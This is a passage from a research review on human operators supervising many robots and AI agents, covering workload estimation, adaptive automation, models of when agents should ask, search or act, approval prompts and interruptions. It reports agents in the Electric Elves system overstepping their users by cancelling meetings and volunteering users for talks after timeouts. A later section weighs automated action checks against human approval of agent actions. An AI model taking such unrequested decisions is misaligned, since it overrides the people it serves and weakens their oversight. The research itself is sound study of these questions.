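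The networks learned to match predictions from IMPRINT Pro, which is itself a model. Most of the validation also depended on the researchers knowing in advance which tasks people would do and when the load would change. They would not have this information in an ordinary workplace, and Adams's group is working on sensors that recognise the current task.

### The control loop

Adaptive automation estimates the operator's load, compares it with a threshold, takes over tasks when the load is too high and returns them when it has fallen. Designers can also have it change when tasks are due, how the system communicates or which information it displays. For example, the robots' software might temporarily plan its own detours, or send text instead of calling.

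A system can also shift work in response to an event that usually makes people busy, rather than an estimate of the operator's state. O'Hara and Higgins visited NuScale, a company designing a nuclear plant with several reactors. When a reactor shut down, the plant would automatically silence that reactor's alarms so that operators could attend to the important ones. A drop in the operator's performance can also trigger the shift, but then help arrives only after her work has suffered.

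The loop can go wrong even with a perfect estimate, because shifting tasks changes the load that the software is measuring. Suppose it takes over when the operator's utilisation exceeds 70%, and the tasks it takes account for 20 percentage points. Her utilisation drops from 72% to 52%. If the software returned the tasks whenever utilisation was below 70%, it would return them immediately, her utilisation would go back to 72%, and the cycle would start again. To prevent this, the designer needs a second, lower threshold:

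return threshold < takeover threshold − load of the shifted tasks

Here the return threshold must be below 50%. If the designer chooses 45%, the operator's workload will be at most 65% once she has her tasks back.

Noise in the estimate causes the same oscillation. During one demonstration in Adams and colleagues' trials, the estimate crossed the overload line repeatedly for 35 minutes. Software with one threshold at 60 would have kept moving tasks back and forth. A common remedy is to wait until the new level has lasted for some time. Two readings in a row are not enough with Heard and Adams's algorithm, because consecutive readings share 25 of their 30 seconds of data. But if the software waits a full minute, it may help only after the operator has dealt with the request that overloaded her. O'Hara and Higgins found no research on how long an arrangement should last before it changes again.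 They suggest borrowing methods used for "chattering" alarms, which switch on and off as a value drifts around a limit.

A 2026 study by Hunt and colleagues bears on how to return tasks. In it, 34 people recruited online watched seven-second clips of a drone swarm in which one drone vanished partway through. After each clip, they named the missing drone's colour and rated their workload from 1 to 7. When the swarm had just shrunk by two drones, people tended to report a workload equal to or higher than when it had stayed at that size. When it had just grown by two, their ratings tended to be equal or lower. Accuracy hardly changed in either case. With changes of eight or more drones, the effect on workload faded, but increases that large lowered accuracy.

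For the delivery operator, this suggests waiting a little after the load falls, then returning robots one at a time. The effects were modest, though, and results from seven-second clips may not apply to an afternoon's work. Hunt and colleagues also suggest using large changes to "shock" the operator out of the leftover load. That seems unwise for increases, since participants described large increases as stressful and did worse after them.

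### Do the shifts help?

Wilson and Russell (2007) tested an aid triggered by physiological signals on people who controlled four simulated uncrewed aircraft and had to find and identify targets under set rules. According to O'Hara and Higgins, sensors recorded participants' brain activity, heartbeat and eye movements. When the combined estimate of workload passed a preset level, the software slowed the aircraft to give participants more time to evaluate each target. It also showed messages about the aircraft's condition in a drop-down tab, so participants didn't have to open a separate display. Performance was 50% better with the aid.

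That figure compares aided with unaided work, so it doesn't show whether the timing of the aid matters. Sebok and colleagues tested this in 2003 with a task in which students kept a moving marker on target. One group received help when EEG showed rising workload. A second group received the same amount of help on the same schedule, regardless of their own workload, and a third received it at random. The first group tracked better and reported less workload than either of the others, so the benefit did not come from the help alone.

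Parasuraman, Cosenzo and de Visser (2009) tested automation that turned on when an operator's performance fell. University students supervised several simulated aircraft and ground vehicles on a reconnaissance mission. They planned routes, answered messages and pressed a key when a known target moved on the map. They worked without automation, with software that always recognised targets for them, or with adaptive software that did so only after their detection of target movements fell below a preset level. They detected these movements best with the adaptive software, less well with constant automation and worst without any. They rated their workload, on a scale from 0 to 100, lowest with the adaptive software and highest without automation. Situation awareness was better with either kind of automation than without, but did not differ significantly between the two.

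In this experiment, adaptive automation worked better than constant help even though it helped less, so the gain cannot have come from more automation. O'Hara and Higgins found that many other experiments compared adaptive automation only with manual work.

Their review concludes that adaptive automation generally improves performance, with exceptions that the research does not fully explain. The results for workload and situation awareness are mixed. One likely reason for the exceptions is that the automation did not help with what the operator found difficult. For example, software that speeds up typing does little for an operator who is struggling to work out why six robots have stopped. In a 2005 air traffic control experiment, adaptive help with gathering information and carrying out actions worked better than help with analysis and decisions. Taylor and colleagues (2013) found that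 badly matched automation sometimes increased workload.

Most of the experiments in the review used students and simulators. Only one specifically tested whether changing the amount of automation helps people notice when it fails. In that 1996 study, participants were about 66% better at detecting failures of an automatic engine monitor after a period of doing the monitoring themselves.

### Surprise, boredom, individual differences and surveillance

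An unrequested shift can disrupt the work it is meant to relieve. O'Hara and Higgins describe a Tetris experiment in which switching an aid on or off interrupted players' mental rotation of the falling blocks. The switches followed a fixed schedule, so some probably came at bad moments. In another study, with simulated ground vehicles, switching under adaptive automation harmed performance when workload was high. The delivery operator might start planning a detour for robot 4 and find that the software has already rerouted it. She then has to work out whether she or the software is controlling the robot, and where it is going.

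A loop that reacts only to overload can also leave the operator with too little to do. It removes tasks when she is busy but doesn't add to her original workload on a quiet day. The National Academies cite research in which periods of manual work kept people more engaged and preserved their skills. A second, lower threshold lets the software offer her work when her workload falls below it, for example by asking her to plan a route that it could have planned itself. But according to Adams and colleagues, most workload algorithms distinguish only normal load from overload, so they cannot detect when the operator has too little to do.

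Estimates also transfer poorly from one person to another. One of Fogarty and colleagues' four administrators chose the rating 5 in 41% of cases and another in 26%, although their jobs were similar. One may have been busier, or they may have understood the scale differently. The two commanders in the 100-robot trials also disagreed about what made them busy, with one giving visual work 35% of the total weight and the other 20%. Designers should therefore record each new operator in quiet and busy periods before choosing that operator's thresholds, and repeat this when the operator's job changes.

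Sensors that detect overload also record when the operator was slow, tired or away from her desk. An employer could use that record to rank staff or to justify giving them more robots. Operators who fear this have a reason to look busy, or to look calm, and either would spoil the estimate. Fogarty and colleagues let participants stop the recording for half an hour by pressing the space bar, put up signs to warn visitors, and allowed participants to ask for recordings to be destroyed afterwards. A workplace system could go further by calculating the estimate on the operator's own computer, passing on only whether she is available and deleting the rest. Task models intrude least, because the dispatch software already needs most of the data they use, so it makes sense to start with one and add sensors only if it misses too much.

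### Letting the operator trigger the shift

Many of these problems are less severe if the operator decides when the automation takes over. Researchers call this adaptable automation, as opposed to adaptive automation, in which the system decides. According to the National Academies' report, an operator who makes the change herself can anticipate it and prepare. A 2021 review by Calhoun, cited in the report, found that adaptable automation generally led to better performance and more favourable workload and that people preferred it, though few studies had compared the two.

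In a study that O'Hara and Higgins describe, Kidwell and colleagues (2012) had students supervise several simulated vehicles, with changes triggered either by the students or by their performance. Students who triggered the changes themselves performed better and felt more confident, but their workload was higher. Asking for help is an extra task, so an operator who badly needs help may be too busy to ask for it.

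Software can adjust how much help operators get without taking the choice away from them. Li and colleagues (2013) let either the operator or a fall in performance trigger help with steering a simulated robot arm, and the operator could override the software's changes. This combination generally gave better performance and lower workload than the alternatives. When asked to choose between the two triggers, participants preferred to trigger changes themselves, because they felt more in control and unexpected changes sometimes confused them.

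However, the systems people prefer are not always the safest. In a driving simulator, Itoh and Inagaki (2014) compared a warning, a stiffer steering wheel and a system that took over the steering when the driver was about to hit a passing car. Taking over worked best, but drivers rated it lowest. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people more readily accept a machine that does what they have failed to do than one that stops them from doing what they want. By that reasoning, the delivery operator would more readily accept a robot that parks itself when she has not answered than one that refuses her chosen route.

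The operator can also set the rules in advance, when she has time to think. *Designing by Degree* (van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for crews who supervise uncrewed naval boats. Before a mission, the crew decides which actions the boats may take on their own and which need approval. A safety-critical action goes ahead after approval or when a visible countdown runs out without a veto. The weakness is that an action can go ahead because a crew member was too busy to see the countdown. The paper identifies mode confusion, a misunderstanding about who is in control, as a risk. Four naval experts judged the designs, two in each of two rounds.

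On a quiet morning, the operator of the delivery robots might set a rule that lets the software plan detours whenever four or more requests are open. A line on her screen would show when the rule is active, and she could cancel it with one button. The software could still suggest a change when it estimates that her load is high, but the estimate would not need to be right every time, because she could ignore the suggestion.

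### One commander and about 100 robots

The most demanding test of workload estimation outside the laboratory came from OFFSET, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. In November 2021, in a mock town on the Fort Campbell army base, a commander in a virtual reality headset sent small drones and ground robots to search buildings, find a target and deal with simulated enemies. Adams and colleagues collected data on 12 shifts, some of which used only simulated vehicles. Two people who had helped develop the system took turns as commander.

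Oregon State University quotes Adams as saying that no single person could drive so many vehicles. Instead, the commander, like a quarterback, selected a "play", such as surveying a building, and made small adjustments. Software chose suitable vehicles, and each one planned its own route. If vehicles blocked each other after launch, they first tried to resolve the conflict themselves.

Adams and colleagues answer yes to the question in their paper's title. Of 12,181 usable workload estimates, 377 (about 3.1%) were in the overload range, which amounts to roughly half an hour at one estimate every five seconds. On the day of an important demonstration, the commander launched as many vehicles as possible, and 16% of the estimates in the first 35 minutes showed overload. After the visitors left, the figure was below 5%.

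The work was sometimes hard for reasons other than the number of vehicles. The longest continuous overload, four minutes and 15 seconds, came on a day when the radio network kept failing. The team had just restarted the system with 30 simulated vehicles, and the commander was trying to issue orders that did not go through. The other commander felt "red lined" when he could not trust the software to choose vehicles. He once had to pick simulated drones by hand from a list that mixed real and simulated ones, knowing that launching a real one by mistake could endanger people nearby. A fan-out calculated from normal operation would not include any of this work.

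The 3.1% figure is less exact than it looks. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers estimated visual workload, probably the largest part of the job, with a fixed average from a task model. That estimate could not change with how much the operator had to look at. On the shifts where the noise meter worked at all, it gave good readings for only about a fifth of the data, and the researchers filled the gaps with random values from the same range. The neural networks were trained on data from people who supervised a single simulated aircraft.

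Stress also distorted the estimates. At the start of the demonstration, the commander rated his physical workload at 18 out of 100, while the algorithm estimated 61. He was not moving nearly enough to explain the difference, and he had just reported high stress. The algorithm also never detected underload. On the last day, one commander was waiting with nothing to do, but the algorithm estimated his workload at 36, well above the underload limit of 25.

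The estimates rose when the commanders were preparing orders or solving problems, so they followed real changes in the work even with poor data. That makes them useful for reviewing a shift afterwards and finding which tasks cause trouble. Nobody used them to move tasks between commander and software during the missions, so the trials tested only the measurement.

One commander used 103 different vehicles over the shift on the demonstration day, but they were not all active at once, and the total included 30 simulated vehicles that joined after the visitors left. The team used 110 vehicles on the last shift, but two commanders shared the work. One said this lowered his workload. The other, whom the sensors did not monitor, felt busier because the two had to keep telling each other what they were doing.

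Other people changed the drones' batteries, watched for danger in the field and kept the network running. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), an account of another swarm in the same programme, lists five human roles, including a swarm health engineer and field support staff. The swarm commander planned the mission, and a separate swarm operator controlled the vehicles. The delivery company's ratio of one operator to ten robots would likewise leave out the people who charge the robots and fetch the ones that break down.

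## Deciding whether an agent should ask, search or act

An agent that lacks a piece of information can ask the operator for it, search records for it, or act on a guess. A question uses the operator's attention, a search uses the agent's time and may find nothing, and a guess may be wrong. The higher her estimated workload, the stronger the case against asking, because an interruption disrupts her more when she is busy.

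### Acting, asking or doing nothing

The basic rule comes from Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*. LookOut, a Microsoft research program, read each email that its user opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It could then fill in an appointment, ask whether the user wanted one, or do nothing. If p is the probability that the user wants the action, and u is the value of each outcome on a scale from 0 to 1, then

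expected utility of acting = p × u(act, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(act, unwanted)

The same formula, with different values of u, gives the expected utility of asking and of doing nothing. The program chooses whichever is highest.

Suppose a delivery robot estimates a probability p that a customer wants a parcel left at the side door instead of the front. Delivering to the right door is worth 1 and to the wrong door 0, so the expected value is p for the side door and 1 − p for the front. Asking the operator ensures the right door, but the interruption subtracts 0.1, so asking is worth 0.9. The robot should use the side door without asking if p is above 90%, use the front door without asking if p is below 10%, and ask in between.

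Those are the rule's thresholds between doing nothing and asking, and between asking and acting. They change with the operator's situation. If she is busy and the harm from an interruption is 0.3, the robot should ask only when p is between 30% and 70%. If the harm is 0.5, it should never ask. Horvitz points out that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, which raises the threshold for acting. Failing to act does more harm when the user is in a hurry, which lowers it.

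The thresholds also depend on what a mistake would cost. If a wrong action costs L and a question costs c, asking beats acting when (1 − p) × L > c, so the agent should act alone only when

p > 1 − c / L

With a one-minute question and a mistake that takes ten minutes to put right, 90% confidence is enough. If the parcel contains medicine and a mistake costs the equivalent of 1,000 minutes, the robot needs 99.9%. An agent with one confidence threshold for every decision will therefore ask too often about small matters and too rarely about large ones. (Whether the agent's stated confidence deserves any trust is a separate problem, which belongs with detecting its limits.)

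LookOut could also do part of a task, which demanded less of the user than answering a question. When it could not work out the day and time of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the likely week and left the rest to the user. Similarly, a robot that cannot choose between two doors could drive as far as the garden path that leads to both. Horvitz did not compare LookOut's choices with those of a simpler program, so the paper supports the logic of the rule more than its practical benefit.

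### When no answer comes

If the user ignored one of LookOut's questions, the program waited a while and then withdrew it. That did little harm, because nobody else depended on the answer. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes what happened when other people did depend on a user's answer. For more than six months, researchers at an institute of the University of Southern California used Electric Elves, a system that gave each person a software agent named Friday. Friday rescheduled meetings when its user was late, offered its user as a speaker and ordered lunch.

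The first version of Friday learned from its user's past answers when to decide alone and when to ask. After asking, it waited indefinitely for a reply, while colleagues sat in the meeting room with no news. The researchers then added a five-minute limit, after which Friday decided for itself. One Friday cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time ran out. Another volunteered its user for a presentation he did not want to give. A third postponed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time, because each postponement followed the rule it had learned, which did not account for the annoyance. A Friday also cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had overgeneralised from a few examples.

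Scerri and his co-authors replaced the single choice between asking and acting with a planned sequence, which they call a transfer-of-control strategy. In their notation, H(5)A means that the agent asks the human, waits up to five minutes and then acts. A strategy can also include D, a change to the deadline, such as postponing the meeting. For an agent that asks and then takes the decision back at time T, the expected utility is

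EU = ∫₀ᵀ P(t) × [Q_user(t) − W(t)] dt + Pr(no reply by T) × [Q_agent(T) − W(T)]

P(t) is the probability density of a reply at time t, Q is the expected quality of a decision by the user or the agent, and W(t) is the cost that the team has run up by waiting until t. The first term covers the cases in which the user replies in time, and the second covers the rest. If the agent postpones the deadline by D minutes at time s, at a cost of C, a decision at a later time t is worth

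Q(t) − W(s) − [W(t − D) − W(s − D)] − C

The team still incurs the penalty for waiting up to s, but after that the penalty grows as though it were D minutes earlier.

Users took about five minutes to reply at their desks, about an hour on a handheld device, and around two days to decide whether to give a talk. Suppose that the user's decision about a meeting is worth 10 points and Friday's is worth 6. Waiting loses nothing before the meeting and 2 points per minute once people are in the room. If the user is at her desk, waiting for her reply after the meeting is due to start would take another five minutes on average, losing 10 points to improve the decision by only 4, so Friday should make the decision itself at the scheduled start. Postponing the meeting by 15 minutes would be better, because it would lose only 1 point and give her a 95% chance of replying in time, for an expected gain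 of 3.8 points. If she has only her handheld, the chance falls to 22% and the expected gain to 0.9 points, so postponing is no longer worthwhile.

A fixed time limit rarely matches such reasoning. Scerri and colleagues show that if the harm from waiting grows at a steady rate and a reply is equally likely at every moment, an agent that was right to ask has no reason to take the decision back later unless something changes, such as the room filling up or a long silence that suggests the user has gone home. Their final version recalculated the best strategy as the user moved about and the meeting approached. It made many thousands of decisions, which they judged consistently sensible. Some users still wanted a guarantee that certain decisions would always come to them, so the researchers added constraints that the calculation could not override.

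### Several agents sharing one person

When ten robots share one operator, a question from one of them delays the answers to the others. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models this delay mathematically. Each agent has one task that is missing one piece of information, such as the longest delivery time a purchasing manager will accept. The agent can do some of the work without it, such as comparing suppliers' prices.

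Time runs in periods, each long enough for one search or one unit of work. At the start of a period, agents may submit questions. If the person turns out to be available, she answers one of them. Meanwhile each agent searches, works or waits. If a search succeeds while the agent's question is still waiting, the agent withdraws the question. The aim is to keep the total expected cost as low as possible, using these quantities:

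| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| w | Cost of each period in which the task is unfinished |
| c | Cost of one search |
| κ | Cost of notifying the person that there is a question |
| η | Cost of the time she spends answering |
| a | Probability that she is available in a given period |
| p | Probability, before any search, that the records contain the answer |
| α | Probability that one search finds the answer, if the records contain it |
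| k | Number of searches that have failed so far |

Every failed search makes it less likely that the answer is in the records at all. After k failures, the next search succeeds with probability

q(k) = pα(1 − α)ᵏ / [1 − p + p(1 − α)ᵏ]

Now take an agent that has finished all the work it can do without the answer. Its question is waiting and the person is unavailable. It should search again if

q(k)(η + w/a) > c

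The left side is the expected saving from the search. If the search succeeds, the person does not have to answer, which saves η, and the task does not have to wait for her. She is available once every 1/a periods on average, so avoiding that wait saves w/a. The right side is the penalty for searching.

In the paper's example, w and η are 1, a is 0.5, c is 0.1, p is 0.6 and α is 0.5, so a successful search saves 3:

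| Failed searches so far | Chance that the next one succeeds | Expected saving (search costs 0.10) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 0.90 |
| 1 | 21% | 0.64 |
| 2 | 14% | 0.41 |
| 3 | 8% | 0.24 |
| 4 | 4% | 0.13 |
| 5 | 2% | 0.07 |

Once a question is waiting, the agent should stop searching after five failures. That limit does not depend on κ, because the agent has already sent the notification. When it should send the question does depend on κ. If κ is 1.5 or less, the agent should ask at once and search while it waits. It should ask after one failure if κ is 3, after three if κ is 8, and after six if κ is 60. When κ is 60, it searches longer than it would with a question already waiting, because success would still make the notification unnecessary. A designer could have the software raise κ when the workload estimate rises, so that the robots search longer before they ask.

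Wang and colleagues show that an agent can be better off asking its question sooner when it has other work to do. Searching would interrupt that work, whereas the agent can keep working while the person answers. An agent with nothing else to do loses little by searching first. In one example, w, κ and η are 1, c is 0.1, a is 0.5, and a single search is certain to find the answer if the records contain it. For values of p between 0.42 and 0.525, an agent without other work should search first, and one with one unit of work should ask immediately. At a p of 0.5, the extra work raises the probability that the person has to answer from 50% to 75%. This range of p is narrow, but when the researchers allowed repeated searches, an extra unit of work increased the expected number of answers in at least 88% of the settings they examined.

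Letting agents withdraw their questions has a similar effect. An agent with a promising search would hold back its question if asking meant giving up the search, but it loses less by asking early if it can keep searching. In the same example, withdrawal lowers the total cost only slightly, from 3.60 to 3.55, and again raises the chance that the person has to answer from 50% to 75%. Across the wider set of cases, it lowered the cost every time and increased the number of answers in 19% to 40% of them. An agent that asks more often is therefore not necessarily worse. But the operator has more questions to answer, so the arrangement is better overall only if η accurately reflects the value of her time. If a company sets η too low, the policy that minimizes the total cost will overload her.

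### Which waiting question comes first

A system can score each waiting question, for example by the urgency of its task, and have the operator answer the highest-scoring one first. *Scalable Operator Allocation for Multi-Robot Assistance* (Dahiya, Akbarzadeh and colleagues, 2022) develops this idea for robots that carry out sequences of tasks and sometimes get stuck. An exact plan for the whole fleet quickly becomes impossible to compute, because the number of combined states grows exponentially with the number of robots. The method therefore calculates a priority called the Whittle index for each robot separately, and the operators help the robots with the highest indices. The index is roughly the largest penalty for using an operator's time at which helping that robot now would still be worthwhile. In simulations, this method came close to the best possible result and beat other methods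 that can handle large fleets.

Wang and colleagues prove that no such score can always be right in their model, where an agent may find the answer itself while it waits. Their example has three tasks. Task A is urgent, with a delay penalty of 4 per period, and there is a 75% chance that its answer is in the records. Task B has a penalty of 1 per period and a 10% chance that its answer is in the records. Task C has a penalty of 0.5 per period, and only the person can supply its answer. The person is always available but answers one question per period, and one search finds any answer the records contain. The table gives the expected total penalty for each order.

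| Waiting tasks | Answer A first | Answer B first | Answer C first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6.100 | 6.135 | – |
| A, B and C | 7.650 | 7.360 | 7.860 |

With only A and B, she should answer A first because its question is urgent. B will probably search in vain in the meantime, but it can wait one more period with little harm. When C arrives, the order reverses, even though A and B are unchanged, because answering A first would probably leave both B and C in the queue. She should now answer B while A searches, since A will probably find its own answer and leave her free for C.

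The gap between the best order and the next best is under 1% in the first case and about 4% in the second, so the example shows that scores can fail but gives no evidence that they fail badly. Wang and colleagues also find that approximate scores can be useful. An index like Dahiya and colleagues' may work well for robots that cannot free themselves, and it is easier to explain to the operator than a priority that changes whenever another robot joins the queue.

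### How much coordination saves

As a practical alternative, Wang and colleagues propose the Pairwise Coordination Policy. It calculates exactly what each task would cost if it had the person to itself, and what each pair of tasks would cost if the two shared her. The difference is the price of sharing for that pair:

price = cost of the pair sharing one person − cost of the first task alone − cost of the second task alone

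If neither task has any work or useful searches left, the pair penalty is the smaller w divided by a. For two blocked tasks with weights of 4 and 1, and a person who is available half the time, it is 1 / 0.5 = 2, because the less urgent task waits two extra periods. The policy adds the single-task and pair penalties to estimate the future penalty of each possible plan, and chooses the plan with the lowest total. When only the person can supply the missing answers, the resulting penalty is at most twice the lowest possible.

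The researchers tested it on 864 synthetic sets of three or four tasks, small enough to calculate the true optimum:

| Rule | Average cost above the optimum | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise Coordination Policy | 0.07% | 1.87% |
| Each agent plans as if it had the person to itself | 1.24% | 21.0% |
| Always ask, most urgent first | 30.9% | 236.2% |
| Search once, then ask | 43.1% | 138.3% |
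| Always ask, in random order | 58.8% | 330.9% |

Most of the improvement comes from each agent sensibly weighing searching against asking, even if it ignores the other agents. Taking the other agents into account saves only another 1.1% on average. In a separate simulation, that saving grew from 2.3% with four tasks to 12.1% with 48. Always asking does fairly well when the person is always available, at 6.3% above the optimum, but very badly when she is available a quarter of the time, at 60.1% above it.

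The policy also needs good estimates. When the researchers made it underestimate the person's availability by 20 percentage points, it did worse than the simpler rule in which agents ignore each other. Its average excess was 0.74%, compared with 0.53% for the simpler rule, and its worst case was 10.3%, compared with 5.8%. An operator's availability is hard to estimate, as the office sensors showed, so a designer with four robots could reasonably choose the simpler rule.

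In a smaller study, agents built on a large language model (LLM) carried out the tasks themselves. Each had to choose, from four suppliers, the cheapest one that met a delivery deadline it had not been told. A search gave it six documents, most or all of them decoys such as old drafts, and a script stood in for the human. The researchers ran ten sets of four tasks in each of four settings. When the scripted human was always available and searching had a high cost, coordination made no difference. The pairwise policy, the agents that ignored each other and the agents that always asked all had the same cost in every set.

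The largest gain came when the person was available a quarter of the time and the cost of searching was high. Each search had a cost of 1.5 and a 24% chance of success, which made it not worthwhile for a single agent, so agents that ignored each other never searched and asked four questions per set. Under the pairwise policy, they made 3.6 searches and asked 3.0 questions per set, because a successful search also left the person free to help another agent. The average saving was 11.2%, with a standard deviation of 27.2%. This is close to the model's prediction of 9.4%, but ten sets are too few to measure the saving precisely.

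The agents made no mistakes in the 640 supplier choices and recognised every successful search. That suits a study of coordination, but it leaves the model's main assumptions untested. The model assumes that every answer from the person and every successful search is correct, and that agents never act on a guess. It therefore omits Horvitz's option of acting without certainty, and the risk of having to redo the work. To add that option for the delivery robots, a designer would have to compare the expected loss from a guess, (1 − p) × L in Horvitz's rule, with the loss from the best plan for searching and asking. The model also treats the person's availability in each period as independent of the period before. Real operators tend to sit down, answer several questions in a row and leave again, so it is worth having questions ready when they arrive.

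### When coding agents should seek clarification

Most AI agents have no figures for p or L, and have to estimate them from a request such as "book a flight to London". Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, get the language model to do this. It lists what the user might want, gives each possibility a probability, predicts how the user would answer a question and estimates the probabilities again for each answer. Then

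value of a question = expected utility of the best action after the answer − expected utility of the best action now

The agent asks the question with the highest value if that value outweighs the drawbacks of asking, and otherwise acts. By this rule, a question is worthless if the agent would do the same thing whatever the answer, no matter how uncertain the agent is.

The researchers tested the method on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping. It matched or beat the best rival method in 18 of 20 conditions, even though they had tuned the rivals' thresholds for each task and each penalty for asking a question. The exceptions matter for a busy operator because they came when the penalty was high. On a mix of animal guessing and diagnosis with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, the method scored 5.01 against the best rival's 3.65 when the penalty was 0.05 per question.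 At 0.10 it scored 1.38 against 2.28, and at 0.20 it scored −0.96, when asking nothing would have scored 0. The model evidently overestimated the value of its questions.

*Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) found a similar weakness. It adapted Dong and colleagues' method to approve a question if the answer was likely to make the agent sufficiently surer of what the user meant. Among the approved questions, the agent's estimates of their value did not correlate with a separate judge's. Agents with a simple budget of requests per session earned 3.0 to 4.2 points more reward at the same expected cost. This is not a fair test of the original rule, because the adapted version measured uncertainty but did not account for the stakes. Still, the result suggests capping the number of questions as a safeguard while the estimates are poor.

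Deciding whether to ask is hard partly because an agent can be unsure for two reasons. *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, by Suri, Mathur and colleagues, separates uncertainty about what the user wants from uncertainty in the model's own predictions. The operator can settle whether a report should cover the financial or the calendar year, but she may be unable to help if the agent is unsure how a software library works.

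Coding agents tend to ask too little, because their developers have mostly optimised them to work alone. In *Ask or Assume?*, Edwards and Schuster (2026) removed details from a standard set of software repair tasks, then used one agent to notice the gaps and another to write the code. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the pair solved 69.4% of the tasks, compared with 61.2% for a single agent. The pair asked few questions on simple tasks and more on complex ones. *CONTRA* (2026) reports that this method still often misses necessary questions. Its own method looks for questions whose answers would change what the code does. When each agent could ask at most five questions, this method identified the necessary ones more accurately than three rival methods with four different models.

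A good question can also come too late. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, removed information from 84 tasks and gave it back after the agent had completed 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the expected number of steps. They reasoned that an answer can help only with work that the agent has not yet committed to the wrong assumption:

value at time t ≤ value at the start × (1 − C(t))

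C(t) is the share of the steps so far that depended on the missing information. On a set of short tasks with software tools, agents that never learned a missing goal solved 40% of the tasks in at least one of three attempts. They solved 78% when they learned the goal after 10% of the steps and 50% when they learned it after 30%. Learning it after 70% no longer helped. Answers about a missing input, such as which data source to use, lost their value more slowly. Agents solved 46% of those tasks with an early answer, 36% with one halfway through and 33% with none.

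According to the paper's summary, an answer after the halfway point is worse than none, but its results for software repair contradict this. Agents that learned the goal after 90% of the steps solved 71% of the repair tasks, compared with 46% for agents that never learned it. A third set of tasks was so hard that timing made no clear difference. The best-supported finding is that agents should check the goal at the start. This also limits Wang and colleagues' advice to keep working while a question waits, because an agent that does not know the goal can do hardly any work that doesn't depend on the answer.

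On their own, the models did not ask at the right time. In 100 sessions per model, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, on average about halfway through, while Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Although GPT-5.2 asked more often than Claude, it succeeded in 3% of its sessions, compared with 11% for Claude. This difference may reflect the quality of the questions, the models' abilities, or both. All three models now have successors.

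### Approval prompts

Many agents ask for permission as well as information, stopping before each command or file change until the user approves it. In 2026, Anthropic published figures on how people use its coding agent, Claude Code. According to Blockchain News, new users let the agent run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, and users who had completed 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The share of turns in which users interrupted the agent also rose with experience, from about 5% to 9%. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that on complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it.

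Anthropic interprets the figures as a change in how experienced users supervise, from approving each step to watching and stepping in. The figures fit that explanation, but also others. Users who approve every action can object at the prompt, so they have less need to interrupt. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, where more goes wrong. The Decoder interprets the same study more cautiously, saying that experienced users don't intervene much more often. The figures don't measure whether users catch the agent's mistakes.

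There are good reasons to doubt that operators who must approve every action catch many harmful ones. Nearly all requests are harmless, so reviewing them means watching for something that hardly ever happens, a kind of task Bainbridge warned about. Each prompt also leaves less attention for the next. Suppose an operator has 40 minutes a day for approvals. If her agents send 200 requests, she has 12 seconds for each, which is enough to recognise a familiar command but not to work out what an unfamiliar one would delete. After a week of harmless requests, she may approve them without reading. Others who see the record of her approvals may then relax their own checks, even though she reviewed very little.

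Anthropic has responded by taking most of these decisions away from the user. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an automated check that reviews each action, allows safe ones and blocks risky ones while the agent looks for another way. Anthropic announced the change for most Claude Code plans in August and extended it to most of its Claude apps in October. In the company's own tests, the check caught more dangerous commands than manual review did. Anthropic has a commercial interest in agents that run longer without stopping, and how well people review depends heavily on how many requests they see and how much time they have. The result is still evidence against assuming that human approval is safer by default.

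If a check decides which actions need approval, the operator never sees the harmful ones it misses. An operator with 40 minutes to review 200 requests has 12 seconds for each. If a check selects 20 of them, she has two minutes for each. If those 20 include 90% of the harmful actions, and she catches 90% of the harmful ones she reads, she stops 81% of all the harmful actions. Reviewing all 200 would be safer only if she could catch more than 81% at 12 seconds each, which seems unlikely. But if the check selects only half of the harmful actions, she can stop at most half, and hurried review of everything might be safer. The case for fewer prompts therefore depends on how many harmful actions the check misses, and measuring that requires someone to review a sample of the actions it let through.

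Horvitz's rule helps determine which prompts to keep. An agent needs little confidence to make a file change it can undo in seconds, but a great deal to delete a customer database. Mirsky and colleagues make a similar distinction for a personal assistant, which might move a routine appointment by itself but should ask before cancelling an important meeting. As with the constraints in Electric Elves, the operator can set a short list of high-stakes actions that the agent must always ask her about, however confident it is. For the delivery robots, the list might include handing over medicine and crossing a tram line by an unapproved route. Keeping the list short gives her a reason to read each request when it appears.

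## Choosing when to interrupt and what to defer

Even when a robot's question is worth asking, the software has to choose when to ask it, because an interruption can become more or less disruptive to the operator within seconds.

### What an interruption costs

*Comparison of Four Primary Methods for Coordinating the Interruption of People* (McFarlane, 2002) describes how an air traffic controller interrupted a Northwest Airlines crew's preflight checklist at Detroit with new taxi instructions and a warning of possible windshear, a sudden change in the wind. The crew dealt with the short call but never went back to the checklist, so they took off with the flaps in the wrong position. They mistook the resulting emergency for windshear and crashed.

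*Memory for goals* (Altmann and Trafton, 2002) offers an account of how people lose a step like this. In this model, each goal has a level of activation in memory, and the most active goal directs what the person does. Psychologists had often described goals as a stack, with each suspended goal waiting intact beneath the current one. In the model, old goals stay partly active and interfere with a new goal until its activation exceeds theirs. Building up the new goal takes time and attention, and meanwhile the suspended goal fades. It comes back when a cue associated with it, on the screen or in the person's thoughts, raises its activation again.

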